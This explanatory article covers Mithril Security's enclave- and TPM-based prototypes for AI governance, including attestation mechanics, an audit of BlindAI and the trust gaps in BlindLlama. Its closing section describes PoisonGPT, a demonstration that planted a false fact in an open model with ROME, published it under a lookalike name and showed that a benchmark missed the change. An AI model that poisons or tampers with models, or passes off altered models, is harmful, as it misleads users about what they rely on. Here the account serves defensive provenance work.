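# Mithril Security and the Future of Life Institute: prototypes for hardware-backed AI governance

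## The company, the institute and the hardware they relied on

Mithril Security is a Paris startup that has built open-source tools for running AI models inside protected hardware since 2021. In 2023 and 2024 it worked with the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, on hardware-backed AI governance, which uses security features in computer chips to enforce or check rules about AI models. They produced two proofs of concept, meaning working demonstrations that show an idea can be built but not that it is ready for use. AIGovTool lets the owner of a model lease it to another party with a usage quota and an off-switch. AICert ties a fine-tuned model (one trained further on extra data) to a record of what went into that training. Both depend on a chip's ability to sign a statement about the software a machine is running.

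### The founders and their first idea

Daniel Huynh, the chief executive, graduated from Ecole Polytechnique, where he focused on applied mathematics and data science, and from the business school HEC Paris, according to *Building and Leading a Privacy-First Startup*, an AI Time Journal interview with him. At Microsoft in 2020, he worked on privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people send sensitive data to a service whose operator cannot read it. In *Our Journey To Democratize Confidential AI*, Huynh recounts that he wanted to spread these methods and pitched the idea to his friend Raphaël Millet, a consultant who helped banks adopt AI services. Millet had struggled to evaluate outside vendors' services without compromising the bank's security or paying for an installation on the bank's own machines. Millet became chief operating officer, Mehdi Bessaa joined as chief technology officer,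 and the three founded the company in April 2021, working remotely because of the pandemic.

Mithril Security published its first blog post on 11 February 2022, according to its archive. Huynh wrote in *This Is Mithril Security* that the team had by then grown from 2 people to 18, with offices at the Paris startup campus Station F and a place in the Berkeley SkyDeck accelerator.

In *Mithril Security Summer Update* (2024), Millet described a dilemma for companies that wanted AI. They could host a model themselves, which was safe but costly and complex, or use a cloud provider's model and risk the privacy of their data. The founders thought that enclaves, isolated environments inside a processor, offered a solution. The slowdown from using an enclave is "often around 20%", according to *Daniel Quoc Dung Huynh*, HackerNoon's friendly profile of the founder. That figure excludes the larger handicap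 of running a big model on an ordinary processor (CPU) when everyone else used graphics processors (GPUs), which later pushed the company to redesign its software.

Mithril was still looking for a market when it began working with FLI. Huynh wrote in autumn 2023 that an early version of AICert had met little demand because few buyers yet worried about tampered models and regulation was fragmented. The company had therefore decided not to launch it as a product. An institute that wants enforceable rules has reason to be interested before buyers are. Mithril's software also suited FLI technically, because an enclave that hides a customer's data from the AI provider can also hide the provider's model from the customer. Millet describes AIGovTool as growing out of this second use of the same software.

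### Rules that outsiders cannot check

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was founded in 2014 and has more than 35 full-time staff in the US and Europe. It describes its purpose as steering powerful technologies towards benefiting life and away from extreme large-scale risks. Its *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) starts from three properties that people want from a safe AI system: provenance, confidentiality and transparency. Provenance means knowing where a model comes from. Confidentiality means keeping secret either the users' prompts or the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Transparency means knowing which model is handling one's data.

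A law can require all of these, but they are hard to check from outside because a user of an AI service sees only the text that a remote server returns. A developer could train a model that meets every safety requirement and then deploy a different one, and users would have no technical means of telling. They also could not detect a malicious operator who serves a harmful model under a respectable name.

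The second publication made the same complaint about training. In *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, Aguirre, writing for FLI, and Millet, writing for Mithril (2024), observe that the EU AI Act and the proposed US Algorithmic Accountability Act ask developers for detailed documentation but rely on their word that it is accurate. Many requirements therefore remain "more declarative than really enforceable". An auditor of ordinary software can often rebuild the program from its source code and compare the result. This mostly fails with AI models, because two training runs on identical code and data can produce different weights, and a large run costs too much to repeat for a check. Publishing the data and code along with the weights does not help, since nothing shows that the weights were produced from them.

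Aguirre and Millet point out that competitive pressure and the experimental nature of the work give even honest developers reasons to under-report how much training went into a model, or how many unplanned changes they made to get a working product. They want auditors to be able to establish the data, computing power and procedure behind a model, and users to be able to identify the specific model they are talking to and look up its evaluations.

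Millet's company had built the proposed remedy, which is a reason to treat the article's claims with some caution. One sentence goes too far in saying that a developer has no technical means of proving to someone else how a model was trained. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a security guide from the US research organisation, lists a paper on zero-knowledge proofs of training, which use mathematics alone to convince a checker without revealing the underlying data. The narrower claim that nobody had a practical method for large models is probably right, and it is enough to support the argument.

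FLI also had a political aim. One objection to compute governance, the regulation of AI through the chips that train and run it, is that governments could enforce it only through intrusive surveillance, or not at all. FLI offered hardware checks as an answer, and hoped that working demonstrations would encourage policymakers and chipmakers to put "more and better versions" of such features into future hardware. It imagined the US leasing advanced models to allied countries, with hardware protecting the model from the ally and the ally's data from the US. To serve as advocacy, the prototypes only had to show that such checks could be built on hardware already on sale.

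### What an enclave isolates

Encryption has long protected data at rest (on a disk) and in transit (across a network), but it does not normally protect data in use. Help Net Security's *Mithril Security raises €1.2 million to protect data privacy in AI* explains that a program must at some point have its data in readable form to compute on it. On an ordinary machine, the operating system can read every program's memory, so whoever administers the machine can read it too.

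Confidential computing protects data and code during processing by using hardware to isolate them from everything else on the machine. The isolated environment is called an enclave or, in much of the literature, a "trusted execution environment". RAND, which had no part in Mithril's projects, explains that an encryption engine encrypts data before it goes out to memory and decrypts it only when needed for computation, so the data should stay protected even if an attacker has taken over the operating system.

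Intel SGX, which Mithril's first products used, is a feature of some Intel processors that creates enclaves on the CPU for individual programs. All other software, including the operating system, stays outside the enclave. The machine's operator still supplies the electricity and network connection, decides when the enclave runs, and can shut it down at any time, but is not supposed to be able to read its contents or change them undetected.

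### Remote attestation, step by step

Isolation is of little use to a distant customer who cannot tell whether the enclave exists. The operator could run an ordinary program, call it an enclave and read everything the customer sends. Remote attestation is the countermeasure, a signed statement by which hardware shows a distant party what software it is running. Huynh, in *Confidential Computing Explained. Part 2*, tells the story with magic hats whose labels only Intel can issue. Without the hats, an exchange goes roughly like this:

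1. As the program loads into the enclave, the processor computes a hash of it. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length, and the smallest change to the input gives a quite different fingerprint.
2. The customer's software sends a fresh random number. The enclave answers with a signed report that contains the program's hash, the random number and a public encryption key that the enclave has just created. The signature ultimately rests on secrets that sit inside the processor itself.
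3. The customer's software checks that the signature traces back to a genuine Intel processor.
4. It compares the hash in the report with the hash of the program it expected.
5. If both checks pass, it opens an encrypted connection with the key from the report. Only now does it send any data.

Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation*, the documentation of a data-privacy platform, describes two methods of checking the signature, both of which rely on Intel to vouch for the chip. In the EPID method, the customer asks an Intel service whether the proof is valid, and the design hides the machine's identity from the customer. In the ECDSA method, the customer or the application's host occasionally downloads certificates from Intel and uses the stored copies, so Intel's service does not have to be online during a check.

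The random number stops an operator from replaying an old report. The key is just as important, because without it the report would prove only that a good enclave existed somewhere. An operator could then forward a genuine report, put his own key into the connection and receive the customer's encrypted data. Engineers call the combination of steps 2 to 5 attested TLS, after the protocol that secures ordinary web connections. Mithril Security reported a critical flaw in the attestation of Apache Teaclave, an open-source project for computing in enclaves, that could let an attacker sit between the two ends of a connection. Teaclave later fixed it.

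For step 4, the customer needs to know the right hash in advance, so he must compile the published source code himself or rely on someone who has. If the software is closed, he can learn little more than that the operator is running the same unknown program as yesterday.

### What a TPM records

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip that records and signs hashes of a machine's software, called measurements. Unlike SGX, it does not isolate a program from the rest of the machine. Aguirre and Millet chose TPMs for AICert because most servers already have one and because a TPM's record can cover machines with GPUs, which SGX cannot protect.

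The recording begins when the computer starts, which happens in stages. Built-in firmware starts a bootloader, which starts the core of the operating system, which starts the rest. In a measured boot, each stage hashes the next one and reports the hash to the TPM before handing over control. The measurements cover settings as well as programs. The documentation of systemd, which manages start-up on most Linux systems, lists the bootloader's configuration file and the kernel command line, which contains the operating system's start-up options. Measuring these options matters because a genuine system can start with a protection switched off. Even a plain machine produces a long list of measurements. *PCR Boot Events*, from the makers of the networking tool strongSwan, reproduces one Ubuntu computer's log, which contains 136 measured events.

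The TPM has little memory, so it does not store the list. It folds each measurement into a Platform Configuration Register (PCR), a register that accumulates hashes and that software cannot freely set to a value of its choice. The operation is known as "extend":

`PCR_new = H(PCR_old || H(item))`

Here H is the hash function and the two bars mean joining two values end to end. The chip adds the hash of the new item to the end of the register's old value, then hashes the result. The firmware company 3mdeb (2020) published a short script that does the same calculation outside the chip. A checker can use this calculation to work out in advance what a good machine should report.

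A simplified example shows why this works. Suppose the register holds a two-digit number, starting at 00, and the hash of a joined pair is its remainder after division by 97. The firmware (hash 12), the bootloader (hash 47) and the kernel (hash 85) load in that order.

- Firmware: 00 joined to 12 gives 0012, remainder 12.
- Bootloader: 12 joined to 47 gives 1247, remainder 83.
- Kernel: 83 joined to 85 gives 8385, remainder 43.

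The register ends at 43. If only the bootloader changes, so that its hash is 48, the register goes to 12, then 84, then 46. If the three original items stay the same but the kernel loads before the bootloader, the register goes to 12, then 24, then 22. Each step starts from the result of the last, so a difference at any step carries through to the final value.

Division by 97 makes a poor hash function because an attacker can easily find an item that produces a chosen remainder. If loading the altered bootloader has left the register at 84, the attacker could choose a next item with hash 82. Joined, the two numbers give 8482, whose remainder is 43, and the register would look clean. Real hash functions produce values of about 256 bits, and nobody knows a feasible way to find an item that produces a chosen value. Arthur and Challener therefore write in *Platform Configuration Registers* that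 extending is a one-way calculation and that software cannot remove a measurement. The usual way to clear the boot registers is to restart the machine, which starts the measuring over.

The TPM reports its register values to others in a quote, which is a set of PCR values signed with the chip's attestation key. Here too, the verifier supplies a random number to prevent replays. The chip will not use that key to sign outside data that imitates one of its own reports. A certificate has to link the key to a real TPM, since otherwise anyone could create a key and sign false values. The machine also sends its log of individual events. The verifier applies the extend rule to the log and checks that the result matches the signed value, which it won't if the log has been altered.

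A TPM of this kind does not stop a machine from booting compromised software. It records which software was loaded and signs that record on request. Someone then has to read the signed record, called a quote, and refuse to deal with the machine. In a cloud data centre, the TPM is often a virtual one (a vTPM) supplied by the cloud provider. The provider then becomes part of the root of trust, which the rest of the proof depends on, so the provider has to be both honest and secure.

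### Three questions that attestation seems to answer at once

A valid attestation gives evidence about which code ran, but only to a verifier who knows the right hash. It is not evidence that the code is safe or that the hardware deserves trust, though people often assume it shows both.

Attestation exposes an operator who swaps the agreed program for another, but people have to read the program to judge whether it is safe. If it had a backdoor, a hidden way to get the data out, from the start, the hash will match and the signature will be genuine, but the data will still leak. Huynh acknowledges that malicious code in a secure environment can leak data, yet he presents attestation as the answer to backdoors because it confirms that the enclave holds "the right code". Millet is more careful about AICert, which logs the software and inputs behind a model but does not audit the code or the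 data for threats. Similarly, a matching hash establishes that a developer used a particular training file, but someone still has to check that file for poisoned data.

All of this depends on trusting the hardware, because anyone who extracts the secret signing key from a chip can sign reports about enclaves that do not exist. RAND repeats a digital-asset storage company's assurance that enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access. The Future of Life Institute was more cautious in 2023, writing that its first prototype was not necessarily deployable as it stood, partly because of "specific hardware attacks that need mitigation". Such attacks matter more in governance than in ordinary cloud computing, because a government that leases a model abroad has to consider an adversary who owns the building and has physical possession of the chip. When a bank rents a server, the threat is a rogue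 administrator, who would have to get past the provider's guards and locks.

### Timeline

Mithril Security's 2022 posts show the order of its early releases but seldom the exact dates, as do its later posts announcing its grant and its last security analysis. Sources conflict on the date of the first funding round. Huynh places it in 2022, but the announcement in Help Net Security mentions GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. A notice by the auditor, Quarkslab's *Security audit of Mithril Security BlindAI*, documents the audit, and PyData's programme entry, *Daniel Huynh* (2022), lists a conference talk. Huynh announced the turn to web agents, programs that operate a browser on a user's behalf, in a post introducing LaVague. Later evidence of that project comes from Chrome Web Store's *LaVague* and an automatic listing, What's Trending in AI's *LaVague*.

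| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Huynh, Millet and Bessaa found Mithril Security in Paris | Huynh |
| 11 February 2022 | First blog post; the company plans to open-source BlindAI, its tool for private use of AI models, the following week | Mithril Security |
| 2022 | The company joins the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group | Mithril Security |
| 2022 | Release of BastionLab, a tool for sharing sensitive datasets | Mithril Security |
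| 2 December 2022 | Huynh presents BastionAI, a tool for private training, at PyData | PyData |
| 2023 | Quarkslab audits BlindAI | Millet |
| 2023 | Release of BlindBox, a tool for running cloud applications in enclaves | Mithril Security |
| 2023 | Announcement of a €1.2 million pre-seed round | Help Net Security |
| Summer 2023 | PoisonGPT, a demonstration with a tampered model | Mithril Security |
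| By September 2023 | Release of BlindLlama, for private use of models on GPUs | Mithril Security |
| September 2023 | First version of BlindChat, a private AI assistant | Mithril Security |
| Second half of 2023 | First version of AIGovTool | Millet |
| 30 November 2023 | FLI publishes its page on secure AI deployment | Future of Life Institute |
| March 2024 | Huynh builds LaVague at a hackathon | LaVague |
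| By mid-2024 | Announcement of an OpenAI cybersecurity grant | Mithril Security |
| 23 July 2024 | FLI publishes the article on verifiable training and AICert | Aguirre and Millet |
| 8 August 2024 | Update of the LaVague browser extension | Chrome Web Store |
| After the summer 2024 review | Blog post on a claimed extraction of SGX keys | Mithril Security |
| 21 January 2025 | Last listed change to LaVague's code | What's Trending in AI |
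| August 2025 | RAND lists AICert as still under development | RAND |
| September 2026 | FLI's website still carries the 2023 page | Future of Life Institute |

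## BlindAI and BlindLlama: private inference on CPUs, then on GPUs

BlindAI was Mithril's first product, and AIGovTool later grew out of it. BlindAI performs inference (running a trained model to get answers from it) inside an SGX enclave. In 2023, BlindLlama extended private inference to large language models, which need GPUs. Nvidia had no GPU available at the time that could take part in an enclave, so Mithril measured the whole server with a virtual TPM instead. This gave weaker protection against the cloud provider, because the provider runs the virtual TPM's software, whereas Intel designed SGX to keep the provider out.

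### The path of a query through BlindAI

Any bug inside an enclave can expose the data there, so Mithril wanted as little code inside as possible. Huynh explains in *Introducing BlindAI, an Open-Source, Privacy-Friendly AI Deployment in Rust* that the team wrote the server in Rust, a programming language whose rules prevent most memory errors. To run the models, the team chose tract, a small Rust library that reads ONNX, an open file format for AI models. Developers can convert models to ONNX from the popular frameworks PyTorch and TensorFlow. The first version used Apache Teaclave's toolkit for writing enclave programs, but the version that Quarkslab audited in 2023 used one from the security company Fortanix.

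The server has two parts, an enclave and a host program outside it. The enclave holds the model, the data and the code that works on them. The host program starts the enclave and carries its messages, but the user does not have to trust the host program. A Python client on the user's computer does the checking.

Mithril Security's *Secure Enclaves* describes the preparation. When the company builds the enclave, it also writes a manifest, a file with the enclave's hash and settings, and ships a copy with the client program. The host machine fetches a certificate for its processor from Intel. The enclave then creates a pair of encryption keys, and the private one never leaves it. After that, a query goes like this:

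1. The client program contacts the host program through an ordinary port and asks for proof.
2. The host program passes the request to the enclave, which produces a report on its own identity.
3. A second enclave, which comes from Intel, signs the report. Its signing key has a certificate that rests on a key derived from the processor itself.
4. The server sends back the signed report, Intel's certificate for the processor and the enclave's own TLS certificate. This connection is still insecure, but a report that someone altered on the way would fail the signature check.
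5. The client program follows the certificates back to Intel and compares the report with its copy of the manifest. If either check fails, it stops with an error.
6. The client program opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. The user uploads a model, or selects one that is already there by its ID, and sends the data.
7. tract runs the model, and the answer returns through the same connection.

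Mithril Security illustrated this with a Covid detector in the project's README. An AI company uploads a model that reads chest X-rays and receives an ID for it. Its client sends a confidential X-ray and gets back a Covid probability of about 0.89. The company then deletes the model.

According to Mithril Security's *BlindAI Core*, the BlindAI server accepted only ONNX files, could not train models, and had no general tools for preparing inputs or cleaning up outputs, so users had to do that work in their own code. A worked example on Microsoft's community site uses ordinary Python code to turn a recording of the words "hello world" into numbers for a speech model, then exports the model to ONNX for BlindAI.

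BlindAI was fast enough for the models of its day. On an Intel server processor, Huynh measured 28 milliseconds for DistilBERT, a small language model that can judge whether a text is positive or negative. Facenet, which recognises faces, took 47 milliseconds, and the speech model Wav2vec2 took 617. He gives no times for the same models outside an enclave, so the figures don't show how much SGX slowed them down. He estimated that purely mathematical alternatives, such as computing directly on encrypted data, were thousands of times slower.

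### What the operator can still see

If everything works, the operator sees neither the X-ray nor the diagnosis. But he carries the encrypted traffic, so he knows who connects, when, and roughly how much data goes each way.

There is also a subtler leak, through the way a program uses memory. Mithril Security says one advantage of Nitro Enclaves, the alternative to SGX from Amazon's cloud business AWS, is that the host cannot see which memory is in use or how a program accesses it. This implies that an SGX host can. The access pattern can reveal information about a secret when the secret affects which memory the program accesses. For example, a text model begins by looking up each word in a table, so an operator who can tell which part of the table the enclave accessed has a clue to the word. Engineers call leaks of this kind side channels.

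Mithril Security's *Threat model* scores five threats by multiplying impact by likelihood, each rated from 1 to 5. Side channels and unknown flaws in the software and hardware on which BlindAI depends score highest, at 15 each. An "Iago attack", in which a hostile operating system gives false answers to the enclave's requests for services, scores 8. Membership inference, in which an attacker uses a model's answers to work out whether a particular record was in its training data, also scores 8. Mithril had no defence against this in place, and an enclave doesn't help because the attacker needs only the answers that the model is supposed to give. Interception of the network connection scores 4.

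The company's threat model left out attacks by anyone with physical access to the machine, which FLI's scenario of a model leased abroad would have to include. The company also assumed that whatever a user uploads is trustworthy, since the user owns it. This holds for a hospital that runs its own model on its own scans, but it doesn't obviously hold for the Covid example, where one party supplies the model and another the X-ray. A malicious company could upload a model file built to exploit a bug in tract, and the patient's data would be in the same enclave.

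### The Quarkslab audit

Mithril hired the French security firm Quarkslab to look for weaknesses in version 0.0.2 of blindai-preview, a codebase later merged into the main project. The work lasted 40 days between January and March 2023, according to Mithril Security's *BlindAI Core Security Assessment* (2023), the company's written reply to the findings. The software was very new, since its public repository, Mithril Security's *blindai-preview* (2023), dates from 16 January of that year.

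The auditors, Goudarzi, Aumaitre and Tofighi Shirazi (2023), agreed the scope with Mithril. They reviewed known attacks on SGX, drew up a threat model, and then tested the server against it in the time available. The threat model included an attacker between the user and the server ("man in the middle") and an attacker who controls the machine running the software ("man at the end"). They did not test the client program. They reported one low-severity vulnerability and seven weaknesses that they classed as informational.

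| Label | What the auditors found | How Mithril responded |
|---|---|---|
| LOW 1 | The server cannot move models to disk when memory runs short, so an attacker can overwhelm it by sending many models | Restricted uploads to a separate port for administrators; other attacks that overload the server remain possible |
| INFO 1 | The enclave runs unsigned, against Fortanix's instructions | Began signing it with a dummy key |
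| INFO 2 | rouille, the web-server library inside the enclave, seems to have some issues | Kept it, because the library is small and has no code that bypasses Rust's memory checks |
| INFO 3 | The code does not handle errors properly | Expects to resolve this as the product matures |
| INFO 4 | Some functions can crash when they should handle an error | Expects to resolve this as the product matures |
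| INFO 5 | The host program sends a zero where good practice calls for a fresh number | Kept the zero and explained why in the code |
| INFO 6 | The client program uses rapidjson, a Tencent library "known for not taking security issues" | Is considering a rewrite of the checking code in Rust |
| INFO 7 | The library for CBOR, the format in which data enters and leaves the enclave, has no maintainer | Maintains its own copy |

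INFO 5 is less serious than it looks. The number fixed at zero belongs to an exchange inside the server, between the host program and Intel's signing enclave, so it doesn't undo the protection against replays. Its purpose is to help the server notice a fake signing enclave early. Mithril Security argues convincingly, citing a passage from Intel's source code, that a fake would fail at the user's end anyway because it lacks the right signing key.

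The reply on INFO 1 depends on how users recognise an SGX enclave, which they can do either by the exact hash of its code or by the company that signed it. Mithril sensibly uses the hash, because relying on the signature would require users to trust anything the company signs. A dummy signing key therefore does no harm. However, Fortanix's launcher starts unsigned enclaves in debug mode, which lets developers inspect a running program and so defeats the purpose of an enclave. Mithril regards this as harmless because the client program checks for debug mode and would refuse to connect.

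That defence depends on the client program, which the auditors did not test. The program checks an enclave against a manifest before sending it the user's data. Mithril Security acknowledges in *How does BlindAI protect your data?* that someone who tampers with the manifest could get round this check. Goudarzi and colleagues found "nothing critical or exploitable in the end", but advised Mithril to harden the client program, which could "easily become an entrypoint for malicious actors".

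The company's account of the result became simpler over time. Its technical reply in 2023 lists all eight findings and accurately says that none could compromise the confidentiality or integrity of user data. Lauverjat's announcement for a general audience, *BlindAI Passes an Independent Security Audit by Quarkslab*, reports "no major issues or vulnerabilities", which could mean either no major vulnerabilities or none at all. In the summer of 2024, Millet wrote that Quarkslab "found no vulnerabilities" and that the review "confirms the security of BlindAI".

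The first half of Millet's statement is slightly wrong, because the auditors did record a vulnerability, though it threatened only the availability of the service, which no enclave can guarantee. The more serious error is the word "confirms", which overstates what the audit showed. Forty days of work by people who knew SGX is decent evidence that an early version of the server was not easy to break into. It is not evidence about the client program, the hosted service that Mithril ran for customers (the BlindAI API), the version for Nitro Enclaves, or anything the company wrote afterwards. A review of BlindAI's code also could not settle whether Intel's processors keep data secret.

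The number of findings is also a poor measure of a system's security. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues in a much larger service, which Meta built to process WhatsApp messages with AI inside protected hardware. Meta fully fixed 16 of them before launch, partly addressed four and deliberately left eight minor ones unfixed. A bigger system gives auditors more to find, and a longer list may mean that they looked harder, so finding three or four times as many issues as in BlindAI doesn't show that Meta's service was less safe.

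### Why SGX did not suit large language models

SGX works only on CPUs, and Millet calls it "quite unrealistic" to use it for models such as GPT or Claude. The reason is mostly the number of weights. Llama 2 7B, one of the smaller language models of 2023, has about seven billion weights, which fill about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each. The computer has to read nearly all of them for every word, or piece of a word, that it generates. GPUs have far faster memory than CPUs and do thousands of calculations at once. But an SGX program cannot send the work to an ordinary GPU without leaving the user's data unprotected in the GPU's memory.

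Mithril Security offered the chat model OpenChatKit only on AWS Nitro Enclaves. These rely on virtualisation, which cloud companies use to divide one physical machine among several customers. Software called the hypervisor keeps the resulting virtual machines apart. Mithril acknowledges that AWS runs the hypervisor and that a Nitro enclave protects data from the cloud operator no better than an ordinary AWS virtual machine does. The company had therefore already accepted a cloud provider as a trusted party before it turned to GPUs.

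By September 2023, Huynh was recommending BlindLlama for language models in a note at the top of BlindAI's launch post. On 30 November, FLI published its page on AIGovTool, which used BlindAI's SGX technology. Mithril Security's *blindai* (2022), BlindAI's code repository, received its last change less than four months later, on 19 March 2024. A copy of the README from June 2024 opens with a warning that BlindAI "is not actively maintained at the moment" and that people should not process sensitive data with it. It is unclear whether the warning was already there when FLI published its page. By June 2026, Mithril Security's *Docs & Security*, the company's product page, listed BlindLlama, AICert, AIGovTool and BlindChat but no longer BlindAI.

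This matters more for security software than for most software. Mithril's response to its highest-rated threat, an unknown flaw in a BlindAI dependency, was to install updates as soon as they came out.

### BlindLlama: measuring a whole server

BlindLlama takes a different approach to keeping the operator out. In *Introducing BlindLlama, Zero-Trust AI APIs With Privacy Guarantees & Traceability*, Huynh describes a "hardened" server from which the company has removed every means of getting in or copying data out, including SSH, which administrators normally use to log in remotely, and the logs they read to find faults. A vTPM measures the software so that users can check that they are dealing with this locked-down server.

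In the first version, a program called the attesting launcher loads the AI model in an isolated container and assembles the proof. A second program, the reverse proxy, handles all traffic between the user and the container. Mithril Security's *Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs)* explains that, besides the usual start-up measurements, the vTPM records hashes of the server's code, the model's weights and the server's TLS certificate. The certificate hash is used for attested TLS, in which the client program checks the live connection's certificate against the hash in the quote and disconnects if they don't match, according to Mithril Security's *Attested TLS*.

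In the launch post, Huynh wrote that the cloud provider endorses the TPM's signature, "so we can be sure" that the data comes from a genuine TPM. But the documentation carried a warning that Azure, Microsoft's cloud, did not yet supply a signed endorsement for the key. Without one, a user could not tell whether the key belonged to a TPM. The client program printed a similar warning, as the sample output in Mithril Security's *Quick tour* shows.

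Mithril labeled this version an alpha and told people not to send it confidential data. The roadmap in Mithril Security's *Welcome to BlindLlama!* listed an alpha without working attestation for early September 2023, a beta with working attestation for early October, and an audit-ready version for early December.

The second version, from December 2023, is the more complete design, and an OpenAI grant supported it. Mithril Security's *Quick tour for BlindLlama-v2 OpenAI* (2023) gives developers step-by-step instructions, and a company whitepaper describes the security for specialists. The developer prepares two disks. The first holds Mithril OS, a minimal operating system with no way to log in. The second, the application disk, holds the model's weights and the programs that serve the model. A tool named dm-verity hashes the application disk block by block, then repeatedly hashes the hashes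 until a single value remains, the root hash, which changes if any weight in the model changes.

The client program carries a list of the values that a correct server should report:

| Register | What it records | What the client program expects |
|---|---|---|
| PCRs 0 to 3 | The firmware of the virtual machine | Fixed values |
| PCR 4 | The operating system's core and the files it starts with, including the rules for the host's network traffic | A value computed from the published code |
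| PCRs 12 and 13 | Start-up options and add-ons to the operating system | Zero, meaning that there are none |
| PCR 15 | The application disk's root hash, which covers the weights, the serving programs and the containers' network rules | A value computed when the developer builds the disk |

Before sending a prompt, the client program makes three checks. It uses the cloud provider's certificates to confirm that the signing key belongs to one of the provider's TPMs, then checks the signature on the quote, and finally compares the register values with its list. If all three checks pass, a user who trusts the cloud provider knows which weights will process the prompt. This partly addresses FLI's complaint that people cannot tell which model is behind an online service.

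The quote proves which network rules are in force, but someone still has to read them to see what they allow. Mithril's stated aim was that nothing should leave the server except the model's answer. The host's rules block most traffic, but they allow connections to Azure's service for machine settings and to DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses. A malicious program on the server could smuggle data out by hiding it in the names it looks up. Adding such a program to either disk would change the measurements. The gap would still matter if the published code already had a flaw that an attacker could exploit while the server was running.

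BlindChat is a chat assistant in the style of ChatGPT that sends prompts to BlindLlama. Mithril Security's *Confidential and trustable AI solutions* also describes BlindChat Local, which runs the model in the user's browser. This version needs no attestation because the conversation never leaves the computer, but a browser on a laptop can run only small models.

Mithril Security never completed BlindLlama's roadmap. The second version is labeled a "prototype", and its code last changed in March 2025. In June 2026, the documentation's front page, Mithril Security's *Welcome to BlindLlama!*, still warned that the software lacked its full security features and that nobody should test it with confidential information. The company's *How we protect user data* states that users cannot fully trust BlindLlama until people have reviewed its code, then cites Quarkslab's audit of BlindAI. That audit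 offers little assurance about BlindLlama because, by Millet's account, the company redesigned the architecture "from scratch" for GPUs.

### What the quote leaves out, and whom the user has to trust

None of the listed registers covers the GPU itself. The quote covers the GPU's driver software, which is on the application disk, but does not identify the chip or its firmware. PCR 2 normally records start-up code from added devices such as graphics cards, but in Mithril's sample file, PCRs 1, 2 and 3 all hold the same value. They would differ if they had recorded different items, so the virtual machine's firmware seems to have logged nothing specific in any of them.

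The larger gap is that the vTPM design leaves both main memory and GPU memory readable to whoever controls the hypervisor, whereas an SGX processor encrypts the enclave's memory. Millet writes in *Choosing your GPU stack to deploy Confidential AI* that the vTPM design has no memory encryption and is open to "memory dumps through the hypervisor". A measurement would not reveal such a theft, because copying memory from outside changes nothing that the vTPM records.

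Azure controls the hypervisor, runs the vTPM and issues the certificate that clients rely on to trust the vTPM's signature. If Azure were dishonest, it could copy prompts out of memory without changing the server Mithril built, or it could run different software and have the vTPM sign the expected values. All three of the client program's checks would pass in either case. The design also assumes that Azure gives customers no tool for reading the memory of a running virtual machine, because Mithril was the customer and the design was meant to keep it from reading users' prompts.

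Mithril Security's *Trust model* claims to remove only the AI provider, Mithril itself, from the list of parties that users must trust. The cloud provider and the hardware makers remain on it. Its *Trusted Computing Base (TCB)* likewise says that users still have to trust the cloud provider's hardware and hypervisor. Mithril chose Azure because of this dependence. Millet explains that Azure was willing to publish a root certificate, which anyone can use to check an attestation quote. Some other providers gave the key only to the customer who rented the machine, so outsiders would have had to trust Mithril's account of the result.

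Mithril's vocabulary for BlindLlama is more misleading than the design. The company calls the vTPM server an "enclave" and refers to "secure hardware", but Millet describes the vTPM version as "a purely software solution". It is more accurately described as a locked-down server, vouched for by a vTPM that the cloud provider controls. When Mithril introduced BlindAI's users to confidential computing, it quoted an industry definition that requires a "hardware-based" protected environment. BlindLlama did not meet that definition.

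Within those limits, BlindLlama was a reasonable product. It worked with any GPU and ran no slower than an ordinary virtual machine. Many businesses already keep their data with Microsoft but worry that a small AI company's staff will read their prompts. BlindLlama addressed that worry, and Mithril compared the resulting privacy to that of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. The design is less suited to governance, because the large cloud companies build and sell AI models themselves. A regulator checking a model on Azure would have to trust Microsoft to report truthfully what ran on its machines.

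### Confidential GPUs and Apple's servers

The hardware that Mithril lacked in 2023 now exists. Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU to support confidential computing, according to *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) by Hazy Research, a Stanford laboratory. Phala, a company that sells access to such GPUs, explains in *GPU TEEs is Alive on OpenRouter* that the chip verifies its own firmware at start-up, sets up a secure link to an enclave on the CPU and signs a report about itself. Millet names two options for the CPU enclave, AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX. Both encrypt the memory of a whole virtual machine, and he puts the usual slowdown below 5%. Together, the CPU and GPU protections close both of BlindLlama's gaps, since the proof covers the GPU and the hypervisor should no longer be able to read the data. However, Hazy Research ran its demonstration on Azure in 2025 and conceded that users still had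 to trust Azure, because part of the software beneath the virtual machine was closed. According to *Platform Baselines*, an online technical guide, every public cloud in 2026 still requires users to trust the provider for at least one component, and only a machine without the provider's virtualisation layer can avoid this. Apple took another route with Private Cloud Compute, its service for running AI requests from Apple devices, which Millet cites as a model for what Mithril wanted to offer. Apple designs the chips, writes the operating system and runs the service, so users don't have to trust a separate cloud provider but do have to trust Apple at every level.

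## PoisonGPT: a demonstration that a model's origin could not be checked

BlindLlama's second version could show users which weights had processed their prompts, but not how those weights were made. Mithril had drawn attention to that gap five months earlier, in July 2023, with a demonstration called PoisonGPT. The company altered one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, and published the result on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, under a name that looked like EleutherAI's. The altered model answered most questions normally, but it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon.

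### Changing one fact

Huynh and Hardouin, in *PoisonGPT*, describe how they used Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a published method for changing a factual association in a finished model without retraining it. ROME treats certain layers of a language model as a kind of lookup table. The internal signal for a subject goes in, and a signal carrying facts about that subject comes out. The attacker supplies a subject and a new answer, in this case "first man who landed on the moon" and "Yuri Gagarin". ROME works out which output signal would lead the model to the new answer, then adds a correction to one layer's table of weights, W:

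`W_new = W + u vᵀ`

Here v is a list of numbers that matches the subject, and u is the desired change in the output. For an input signal x, the output changes by u multiplied by a number that measures how well x matches v. That number is large for the moon landing and should be close to zero for unrelated subjects, so most other answers stay the same.

Huynh and Hardouin ran the original and edited models on a benchmark called ToxiGen to show that routine testing would miss the edit. The models' accuracies differed by only 0.1%. They argue that if Hugging Face had screened uploads with such a test, the edited copy would have passed whenever the original did.

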